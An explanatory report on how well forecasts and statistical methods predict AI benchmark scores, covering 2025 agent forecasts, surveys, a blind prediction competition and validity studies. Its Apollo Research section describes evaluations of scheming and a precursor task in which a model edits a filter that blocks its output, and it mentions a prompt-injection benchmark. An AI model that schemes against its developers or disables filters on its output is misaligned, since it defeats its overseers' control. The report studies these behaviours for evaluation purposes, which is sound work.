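The same article forecast that models would reach the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at about 6 × 10²⁵ training operations, with about a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. Checking this forecast requires knowing how much computation developers used, a figure missing from Costa's record for every closed model from 2026.

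In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score a developer could expect from a given amount of computation. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a boundary that only 2% of models should exceed. They split open models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary on one period and checked it on the next.

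On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning), the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two points of the intended 98%. This is a weak check, because a boundary at a score of 100% would also pass it. A second measure, which also penalises boundaries that are too high, was about 21% lower than for a boundary that ignored computation, so including computation helped moderately.

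Newer models exceeded the boundary more often than intended on the hardest problems in MATH. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more models from April 2024 to March 2026. Nearly all the best scores still fell below the old boundaries, and most of the exceptions were again on MATH.

### The 2025 agent forecasts

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published dated forecasts for three AI agent benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Unlike Ruan and colleagues, they wanted to predict the best scores of future models, so they had to forecast capability as well as how it relates to benchmark scores.

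They compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores from either release date or training computation. Two methods predict the score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score. The measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI's capability scale could be used instead.

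To back-test the routes, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for the leading models across six benchmarks.

| Intermediate measure | From training computation | From release date |
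|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers chose the route from release date through Elo, although it came second, because developers no longer disclose training computation for most leading models and some of those models lacked the benchmark scores needed for the first component. The gap between 8.2 and 9.5 is small for a test with so few leading models. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

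Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for two levels of elicitation. For *low elicitation*, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench using one simple harness with a command line, Python and a file editor. For *high elicitation*, they added the best publicly reported scores, which came from many harnesses. The difference was large on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

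The third benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR. A score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert baseline, but higher scores are possible. The forecast used results for eight models that METR had tested with little elicitation.

The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which gives the best scores reported by the end of 2025.

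| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Best score by end of 2025 | Did elicitation match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | Broadly |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | No comparable result | – |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | Broadly |
| Cybench, low | 55% | No comparable result | – |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 | No |

The high-elicitation forecasts missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 points in the opposite direction on Cybench. Both were more accurate than predicting no change. OpenAI had already reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for its o3 model in December 2024, so predicting no change would have missed by 9 points. On Cybench, where the best score was about 35%, it would have missed by 47 points.

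The low-elicitation forecasts are harder to judge because they apply to one particular harness, while the best reported scores are not limited to that harness. *AI in 2025* gives 74% on SWE-bench for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If a simple harness produced those scores, the forecast of 54% was about 20 points too low.

The RE-Bench forecast missed partly because conditions differed. *What will be the best normalized score achieved* reproduces the rules for the 2025 question, which allowed special harnesses and other ways to improve results at run time. The score of 1.13 also covers only five of the seven tasks. The tasks have different maximum scores, from 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average for five of them is between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which five. The gap of 0.40 is still large, so the forecast probably underestimated progress.

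Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when systems would reach certain scores:

| Milestone | Median forecast | 95% range | Reached by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | April 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | December 2025 |

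The forecast date for SWE-bench was almost exactly right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. *SWE-bench* reports that the second score was averaged over five trials at maximum reasoning effort, so it is a fair test of the high-elicitation forecast but not of the low-elicitation one, which predicted 90% in January 2028. The date's accuracy was also partly luck, because the forecast assumed a smooth rise, while the best score barely moved for months and then jumped by 13 points.

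Scores on Cybench rose faster than forecast. AI World reports that Mythos Preview solved every challenge on the first attempt, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier reached about 100% with up to 30 attempts. Accounts differ on whether Opus 4.6 needed the extra attempts. If it did not, systems passed 90% in February, before the forecast's 95% range began. Anthropic ran only 35 of the challenges, so the comparison is less exact.

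Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because almost all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. The later results on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning. They also had few Cybench results from developers who had tried hard to raise their scores, so their forecast for high elicitation was only 11 points above the one for low elicitation.

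### Human forecasts for 2025

The same benchmarks appeared in a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores AI systems would reach by the end of the year. The survey also included OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
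|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores include results for o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points, while a prediction of no change would have missed by 30. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project describes the combined forecasts as about right on benchmarks. This is fair for the overall pace, but the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were 20 and 13 points too low.

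The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because errors offset each other. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the o3 announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The measurements also changed. OpenAI ran the test that produced the starting score of 24%, but Epoch AI ran the one that decided the outcome, and its highest score for o3 was only 18.7%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score partly reflects a different test.

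Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The ranges were well calibrated on average, but everyone was predicting the same five results, so calibration could easily have been worse in another year.

People and statistical methods made similar mistakes. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey's median was 88% and the high-elicitation forecast of Pimpale and colleagues was 87%. For Cybench, they were 62% and 66%. A separate group of 8 to 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gave 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified and 70.3% for Cybench. All three forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so averaging them would not have removed the errors. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI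 progress, predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The respondents' explanations suggest why they underestimated Cybench scores. Some expected the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier results. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills because doing so would attract scrutiny. The best published score depends on what developers choose to publish as well as on what their systems can do.

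### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Its questions cover the whole year, so the forecasts cannot be fully compared with results until the year ends.

In another survey, which opened on 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The longest time horizon was then 1.5 hours. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from forecasters with strong records and 3 from the public. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so respondents did not all have the same information.

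Some forecasts of single achievements have come true. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, after every model had failed the last problem in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems earned perfect scores in July. Forecasts like this are easy to check but provide little evidence of how accurately anyone can predict a pass rate, because a system that barely solves the problem counts the same as one that solves it easily.

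### Ceilings on old tests

In Ruan and colleagues' data, large models had almost reached the maximum score on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande. If models reach the maximum on every benchmark behind a component, the component stops rising even as models continue to improve, and forecasts for harder tasks are too low. Elo ratings have no maximum, which is one reason Pimpale and colleagues used them. But an Elo rating only compares a model with the others on the site, so its meaning can shift as the set of models changes.

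The target benchmark also has a maximum achievable score, which forecasters have to guess. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that SWE-bench Verified could reach 100%. If 10% of the items were impossible to pass and systems otherwise improved as predicted, a forecast of 95% should have been 85.5%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the items are faulty, and found that 87% had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so neither figure was a reliable guide to the limit, and items that no system has passed so far may still be possible.

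Evaluators often replace a test when scores approach the maximum, and earlier forecasts then have to be converted to the new test's scale. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of METR's time-horizon measure. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. With so few systems, the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. An accurate forecast on the old scale could therefore look wrong on the new one.

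### New training methods

Using a curve fitted to old models to predict new models' scores assumes that the relationship between general ability and scores on the target test stays the same. Training methods can change that relationship. For example, in late 2024 developers began training models to reason at length, which helps much more on some tests than on others.

The relationship between scores on two tests can change greatly over time. Zhang and colleagues estimated the highest score that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of their data. On the hardest MATH problems it rose from 3% to 94%, but on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. A curve fitted only to the early models to predict MATH scores from MMLU-Pro scores would have missed this change, however well it had done in back-tests from that period.

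Such a change may not show in the old scores, but results from a few new models can reveal it, and a forecaster can then refit the curve. Ruan and colleagues list heavier use of computation at run time among the cases their work did not cover, and Pimpale and colleagues say it could invalidate their own forecasts.

### Which forecasts people remember

Predictions about AI that come true get more attention than those that don't. Suppose 20 people forecast the same score and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The closest forecast will usually be within half a point of the outcome. Anyone who sees only that forecast will think the score was far more predictable than it was.

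Lists that include failed forecasts help to correct the bias from reporting only successes. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a system would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but Gemini 3 Pro's high score was 37.2%. Surveys that fix their questions in advance and publish every median are better still, because nobody can drop the failures afterwards.

Survey respondents can also be a selected group. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. A group that expects rapid progress will tend to forecast well in a year when progress is rapid. But the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than those who expected them later, which suggests that optimism alone does not explain the good results.

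## A blind competition on hidden benchmarks

Forecasters who record their predictions can't be influenced by hindsight, but they may wait a year to find out how well they did. A competition can check predictions much sooner if it uses existing results and hides them from entrants. Stanford's AI Measurement Science lab (AIMS) runs one such competition, the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, accepted it as one of 16 competitions for its 2026 meeting.

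Submissions opened on 1 September 2026. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* gives the deadline as 30 November, but the launch notice, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, gives 20 November. AIMS planned to freeze the ranking and check the leading entries by hand from 1 December. NeurIPS gives each competition a workshop to present its results, and AIhub's *Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) lists the conference for 6 December. AIMS had not announced final results by 5 December, so the evidence below comes from two teams' reports on their own entries.

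### What entrants predict

AIMS split its benchmarks at random into a public pool, which entrants can use to develop their methods, and a hidden pool for scoring. Entrants submit code instead of predictions. The code receives the text of one item and a description of a system, including its name, developer, release date, harness and reasoning setting. It returns the probability that the system passes the item.

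The code first predicts without any results from the hidden benchmark (a cold start). The platform then reveals the system's results on 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the benchmark's items, and the code predicts again at each stage. Entrants can write a rule for choosing which items to reveal or leave the choice to chance. Only half of the benchmark's items can be revealed, and predictions are scored on the other half, so the code never receives a result that it has to predict.

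The code may call commercial language models, but AIMS rejects entries that turn on web search, which would let a model look up results. A model's training data could still include results hidden from the entrants, because AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, the collection behind the competition, consists largely of results that other researchers had already published.

The data bank holds 92.1 million results from 781 systems on 270 benchmarks. Of the 678 systems with a known release date, 426 came out before 2025 and only 68 in 2026. Because AIMS split the benchmarks at random, the hidden ones should be about as old as the public ones. The competition therefore tests whether a method works on other benchmarks from the same period, which is easier than predicting how next year's systems will do on next year's tests.

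Entrants also have to predict the recorded result, even if it is wrong. If a grader marked a correct answer wrong, the best prediction for that item is a fail. For some items, a result of 1 doesn't mean that the system succeeded. In LLMail-Inject, which tests whether malicious emails can manipulate an AI email assistant, a 1 means that the attack worked, so a method that expects stronger systems to get more 1s could be badly wrong. Some records are also selective. For WeaveBench, a test of computer use, the data bank has only selected runs from a gallery, and their pass rate may differ from the rate on the whole benchmark.

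### Why the score favours early accuracy

The competition calculates a Brier score at each of the six stages and combines them:

final score = 0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

B₇, for example, is the Brier score after seven graded answers. A constant prediction of 50% gets a final score of 0.25.

The weights come from plotting the Brier score against log₂(n + 1), where n is the number of graded answers, and taking the average height of the curve. At the six stages, log₂(n + 1) equals 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the stages are evenly spaced and going from no answers to one counts as much as going from 15 to 31. The first and last stages get half the weight of the others because each borders only one interval. The stages with 0, 1 and 3 answers have half the total weight. If the plot used n itself, they would have only 16%.

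This suits someone who has to pay for every graded answer. But the cold start, before the first answer, has only a tenth of the weight. An entry that cut its Brier score there from 0.25 to 0.20, with no other change, would improve its final score by just 0.005. The winning method may therefore not be the best one for a test that nobody has taken.

The platform scores each system separately, so the Brier score doesn't measure how well a method ranks systems. It also doesn't isolate the error in the predicted pass rate, because a method can lower its score by telling easy items from hard ones.

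### A prediction from a prior and two counts

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, describe an entry of less than 8 kilobytes that ignores the text of the items. It gives every item in a benchmark the same probability:

prediction = (2m + s)/(2 + n)

Here m is the *prior mean*, the estimate of the system's pass rate before any results from the new benchmark. There are n graded answers, of which s are passes. The formula follows from describing the initial uncertainty about the pass rate with a *Beta distribution*, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The prior has the same effect as two extra answers with a pass rate of m.

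Suppose m is 60%. If the system passes the first item, the prediction rises to 73%, and if it fails, the prediction falls to 40%. After two passes in three items, the prediction is (1.2 + 2)/5 = 64%. After 22 passes in 31, it is (1.2 + 22)/33 = 70%, close to the system's actual rate of 71% on those items. The prior has 40% of the weight after three answers but only 6% after 31. By then, changing m from 10% to 90% would move the prediction by less than five points.

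The same model gives a standard deviation for the unknown pass rate, which in the example falls from 28 points before the first answer to 20 after three answers and 8 after 31. Ergun and colleagues did not check how often ranges based on these figures contain the true rate.

They tried several weights for the prior on a panel of public results. A weight of two answers gave the best final score, 0.200. A weight of half an answer gave 0.208, because the first answer or two moved the prediction too far, and a weight of 32 answers gave 0.229, because the prior still outweighed the evidence at the last stage.

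The program sets m by averaging the model's pass rates on earlier public benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally. If the model has results from fewer than two families of benchmarks, the program uses the average for all models, which is about 51%.

The entry scored 0.188 in its only online run, 25% below the 0.25 that a constant guess scores. The score is self-reported, and the team did not release the detailed log.

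The public panel has 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, and for each one the researchers left related benchmarks out of the prior. The entry scored 0.2003 with this prior and 0.1996 when they replaced it with 50% for every system, so the earlier benchmarks did not help, and almost all the improvement came from the graded answers.

One reason is that 46 of the 79 pairings had no system-specific prior, so they got the overall average, which is close to 50%. The other 33 don't seem to have gained much either. Before the first answer, the average Brier score across the panel was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.250 from guessing 50% every time. A bad prior did do harm, though. Starting every system at 10% gave a final score of 0.242, and starting at 90% gave 0.232.

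### The value of a few results

The panel also shows how quickly predictions improve once a system has started the new test. Ergun and colleagues report the calibration error within each pairing. Their program gives every item in a pairing the same probability, so this error is the difference between the predicted and actual pass rates.

| Graded answers | Weight in final score | Brier score | Average error in pass rate (points) |
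|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.253 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.223 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.200 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.187 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 20% | 0.178 | 8.0 |
| 31 | 10% | 0.174 | 6.1 |

The first seven answers produced 84% of the total improvement in the Brier score. After that the score barely changed, but the error in the pass rate fell by almost half, from 11.0 points to 6.1. This is because the Brier score includes variation that this method can't predict. If a system passes 70% of items, the best the method can do is give every item a 70% chance, and the expected Brier score is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An error of 11 points in the pass rate adds only 0.11², or about 0.012, to that score. Someone who wants to know the pass rate therefore has more reason to collect further answers than the competition's score would suggest.

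These figures come from a panel that the team used repeatedly during development, so they may be slightly optimistic. They also assume a random sample of items, but the first results from a real new test could come from its easiest section.

A few answers predict a full score better when other systems have already taken the test. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimated results on a 500-task coding benchmark from 25 tasks. The plain pass rate on 25 random tasks missed the full result by an average of 7.0 points. Adjusting for how hard those tasks had been for other systems reduced the error to 4.8 points. An adaptive test, which uses the answers so far to choose the next task, reduced it to 3.2 points. Running so few tasks saves considerable money, since a full run can cost hundreds of dollars. But the difficulty estimates came from other systems' results on the same tasks, which a forecaster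 facing a cold start doesn't have.

A system's own results on other benchmarks also help predict its score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on newly released models and found that a few scores from the new model improved predictions more than adding old models to the matrix did.

### Estimates from a system's name

To get a better starting point, Shan and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 in their entry to estimate what share of the benchmark's questions a system would answer correctly. The prompt contains the description of the system and up to eight questions from the benchmark. It also includes eight examples of other systems with their measured pass rates on public benchmarks, to show the scale. This differs from forecasting a score from a description of the test, because the model is given some of the actual questions.

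The program moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards 50% and then counts it as four answers:

prediction = (4m + s)/(4 + n)

If Claude estimates 80%, m is 72.5%. The prediction is then 70% with two passes out of three, and 71% with 22 out of 31. The full entry makes further adjustments, for example by using other systems' revealed answers on the same benchmark.

The table shows how accurate Claude's estimates were on two sets of public results, and how many of the system's own graded answers would be needed to match that accuracy.

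| Public results used | Typical error of a 50% guess (points) | Typical error of Claude's estimate (points) | Worth in graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 pairings, 24 benchmarks | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| 400 pairings, 44 benchmarks | 25 | 13 | 8 |

The first figure is the rough one given earlier, with a range from zero to ten answers. The second set is stronger evidence because the researchers downloaded its benchmarks after submitting their final entry, whereas they had used most of the benchmarks in the first set during development.

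Most of the useful information came from the system's name. On a sample of 71 pairings, Claude's estimate was as informative as seven answers when the prompt named the system and one answer when it didn't. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon did about as well as Claude. All three language models ordered 77% to 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordering by release date.

Some of that information is visible in the name. Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to predict scores from each system's developer, release date and features of its name, such as its version number, its size and words like "mini" or "pro". On a larger set of results, the regression ordered 74% of pairs correctly, while Claude ordered 82% correctly from the name alone. Someone without access to a language model could therefore get much of the benefit from a simple formula if they had other systems' scores to fit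 it to.

The competition's trial runs tested the estimates on benchmarks that the team had never seen. Each run scored an entry on eight or nine pairings from a set of seven hidden benchmarks. Over five runs, which covered 39 different pairings, the estimates made before the first answer had an average Brier score of 0.199 (90% interval 0.166 to 0.227), compared with 0.250 for a guess of 50%. They had lower error than that guess on 33 of the 39 pairings and on six of the seven benchmarks. This is good evidence of an advantage at a cold start, but seven benchmarks are too few to show how large the advantage would usually be.

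The advantage fades after about seven answers. In simulated competitions, the predictor's error by then was nearly the same whether it started from Claude's estimate, from 50% or from the system's true pass rate. Shan and colleagues also simulated the estimate's effect on eight public benchmarks that they had not used in development and that named their systems. The average change in the final score was close to zero. The score improved by 0.021 on one benchmark and worsened by 0.023 on another.

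### Systems and benchmarks newer than the language model

Most results in the table above involve systems from before Claude's training cutoff in June 2026. On the eight newer benchmarks described earlier, Claude's lead over release date was only two percentage points and may have been zero.

Shan and colleagues also tested Claude on 44 systems released after the cutoff, using Epoch AI's table of scores. Claude beat release date by eight points, with an interval from 5 to 12, but beat the regression on name features by only three points, with an interval that reached zero. Its advantage over release date came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. It did no better than release date within either group.

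GPT-4.1, an older model whose training data ends in June 2024, showed a sharper drop. For systems released before then, its share of correctly ordered pairs was 21 points higher than that from sorting by release date, but for later systems it was 4 points lower.

Claude's lower familiarity with the newer systems probably doesn't fully explain why it predicted their scores less accurately. On Epoch AI's table, the regression on name features lost about as much accuracy on these systems as Claude did, even though it has no memory of published scores. Newer systems may be harder to tell apart by name, developer and date.

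All of these comparisons concern order. The only evidence on the accuracy of predicted pass rates is a pilot on 13 pairings with systems released in June 2026 or later. Claude's typical error was 30 points, compared with 32 for a guess of 50%. The pilot is too small to settle the matter, but it gives no reason to trust Claude's estimate of a brand-new system's pass rate. Most systems in the data bank are older, so the competition may make language-model estimates look more useful than they would be for a developer about to release a model.

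### Rating single questions

Language models were much worse at judging which questions are hard. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was IKP, which tests recall of facts at seven levels of obscurity. Obscurity may be easier for a language model to recognise than other kinds of difficulty.

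The ratings added little to the entry. In simulated competitions on the development benchmarks, the predictor scored 0.2012 without either kind of language-model input, 0.1992 with only the question ratings, 0.1941 with only the estimate of the system's pass rate, and 0.1924 with both.

These were single ratings of overall difficulty, which also did worse than detailed ratings in the ADeLe experiments. An entry that used ADeLe's 18 scales might separate items better. But it would need to estimate how each system responds to the different demands, and many of the systems have results on only a few public benchmarks.

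### Why earlier scores predict order but not level

Two of the findings by Shan and colleagues seem to conflict. Published scores on other benchmarks best predicted the order of new systems, getting 83% of pairs right. Yet on the 277 pairings, neither a system's average on other benchmarks nor the average pass rate of all systems on other benchmarks was worth any graded answers as an estimate of the system's pass rate.

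The main reason, as the first section explained, is that a pass rate depends on how hard the new benchmark is, which earlier scores don't show. Once the researchers added other systems' results on the target benchmark, the estimate became as informative as seven answers.

The averages also rely on sparser records than Epoch AI's table, which gave the 83% figure. To measure the effect, the researchers summarised each system with two general factors. Factors from the sparser records explained 22% of the differences between systems on new benchmarks, compared with 39% for factors from Epoch AI's table. More complete records would therefore better show which systems are stronger, but they still could not show how difficult an unseen test is.

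Adding Claude's estimates to these factors cut the remaining squared error by 42% with the sparse factors and by 32% with those from Epoch AI, so the estimates contained information that the factors lacked. That information might be, for instance, a system's unusual strength at coding or a benchmark's difficulty, inferred from the sample questions. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

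### Comparing the entries

The 0.188 that Ergun and colleagues report is not directly comparable with the other team's scores, because the runs used different systems. The final version of Shan and colleagues' entry scored 0.181, 0.130 and 0.164 in three trial runs. Their early versions, which did not use a language model, scored between 0.158 and 0.170, better than most of the runs that used Claude's estimates.

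This doesn't mean the estimates did harm, because some runs are easier than others. When many systems in a run pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, even a method that gives every item the same probability can get a low Brier score. With eight or nine pairings in a run, which pairings are drawn can easily affect the score more than the method does. Comparing Claude's estimates with a 50% guess avoids this problem because both are scored on the same pairings.

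To rank the methods fairly, a scoring pass must give every entry the same pairings. Even then, the ranking will apply only to the recorded results in AIMS's hidden pool. The ten leading teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so other researchers can run it on benchmarks and systems created after the code was written.

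## Comparisons between tests and the more realistic tasks they stand for

A method can predict one benchmark from others and still predict performance on real work poorly. Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, a program or a language model often grades the answers, and developers train models on similar tasks. These shared features, which real work often lacks, can raise the correlation between two benchmarks without making either a better predictor of, for example, whether a software project will accept a model's code.

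Some researchers compare results on a test with results on an *outside criterion*, a harder, more realistic or more important task that evaluators want the test to predict. This measures the test's *predictive validity*, which evaluators who rely on proxy tasks otherwise have to assume. Outside criteria often require expert judgement, so these studies tend to cover few systems.

### Apollo Research's early-warning tests

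Evaluators use *precursor tests* to detect the components of a dangerous ability before the ability appears. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, built two sets of precursor tests for *scheming*. A model schemes when it deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs.

One set of tasks tested self-reasoning. In one task, a model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked, so it had to notice that something was changing its output and then edit the filter. The other set tested theory of mind, the ability to track what someone else knows. In one task, a model ordered supplies for a gender reveal party and had to keep the user from learning the baby's sex early.

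In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests of scheming itself. Their settings were still artificial, but they measured much more directly what the precursor tests were meant to predict. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two suites on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

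Apollo pooled its tests of two precursors to scheming, self-reasoning and theory of mind, so the results do not show which was the better predictor. Together, the precursors explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions of the tests were somewhat useful, but Apollo describes the hard ones as "neutral or actively misleading".

A precursor task gives an early warning only if models succeed at it before they succeed at the dangerous task. Precursor scores were mostly higher than scheming scores on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo also looked for pairs of thresholds where no model scoring below the precursor threshold scored above the scheming threshold. Some pairs had few exceptions, but many of these pairs were almost trivial, such as one with a scheming threshold of 0.85.

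According to Apollo, the hard precursors often depended on a single unexpected insight. Without a hint, even very capable models often failed to check whether a filter was changing their output, and scored zero. Such a zero is weak evidence of whether a model could scheme.

The scheming tests may also partly explain the poor prediction, because they measure a model's willingness to scheme as well as its ability. Precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with a general capability index, while scheming scores correlated at 0.41. If general capability were the only link between the two suites, their scores would be expected to correlate at about 0.34 (0.82 × 0.41), and precursor scores would explain only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores.

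The many runs make each model's scores fairly precise, but 22 models are few for estimating a correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.76, and that range assumes more independence than models from the same developer provide. The study is good evidence that these precursors were too unreliable for high-stakes decisions, but weak evidence about precursors in general. Apollo warns against broad conclusions and recommends testing the dangerous ability directly where possible.

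### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model by running automatic tests on its code. In a real project, the people responsible for the code, called *maintainers*, also read each proposed change, or *pull request*, before they *merge* it into the project. METR has compared the two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

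| Problem found in review | Failed the tests (11 requests) | Passed the tests (4 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Code that passed the tests was much more likely to work than code that failed them, but it had most of the other problems about as often. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each pull request that had passed. The sample is too small to measure the gap precisely. Even if 18% of such pull requests were good enough to merge, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in twenty.

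The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without being told which requests AI had written. The code came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its work accepted got an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment.

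Some of the rejected code did not solve the problem or broke something else, and some worked but was too long or ignored the project's conventions. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which were a problem in nearly every request in the first study. The gap could therefore be larger under normal rules. METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers can usually revise their work.

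OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also be too strict. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked a few of these changes and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks, so this assumption probably had little effect on the gap.

The order of the models also changed. When METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, GPT-5 ranked second of the five models by automatic grading (39 minutes) but tied for last by maintainers' decisions (2 minutes). Of the ten pairs of models, six kept their order, three reversed it and one became a tie. These horizons are unstable because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length. But METR also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models, which may explain its lower rank.

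### Constant and changing gaps

A forecaster who knows the gap between test scores and acceptance rates can correct for it, but the correction depends on how the gap changes as scores rise. Suppose a model now passes the tests on 60% of tasks and has an adjusted acceptance rate of 36%, and the forecaster correctly predicts that next year's model will pass on 80%.

| Assumption about the gap | Predicted acceptance next year |
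|---|---|
| There is no gap | 80% |
| It stays at 24 points | 56% |
| It stays the same in logits | 60% |
| It widens by 9.6 points a year | 46% |

A constant gap of 24 points between test scores and acceptance rates would lower every forecast equally, leaving the ranking of systems and the rate of progress unchanged. The gap cannot stay constant across the whole scale, because a model that scored 20% on the test would have a negative acceptance rate. A constant gap in logits avoids this problem.

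If the gap is widening, a fixed correction becomes less accurate every year, and forecasts that use it give dates that are too early. With test scores rising by 20 points a year, acceptance would reach 56% after one year if the gap stayed at 24 points, but only after almost two years if the gap widened by 9.6 points a year. If developers began to train models for code quality, the gap might narrow instead, and a fixed correction would make forecasts too low.

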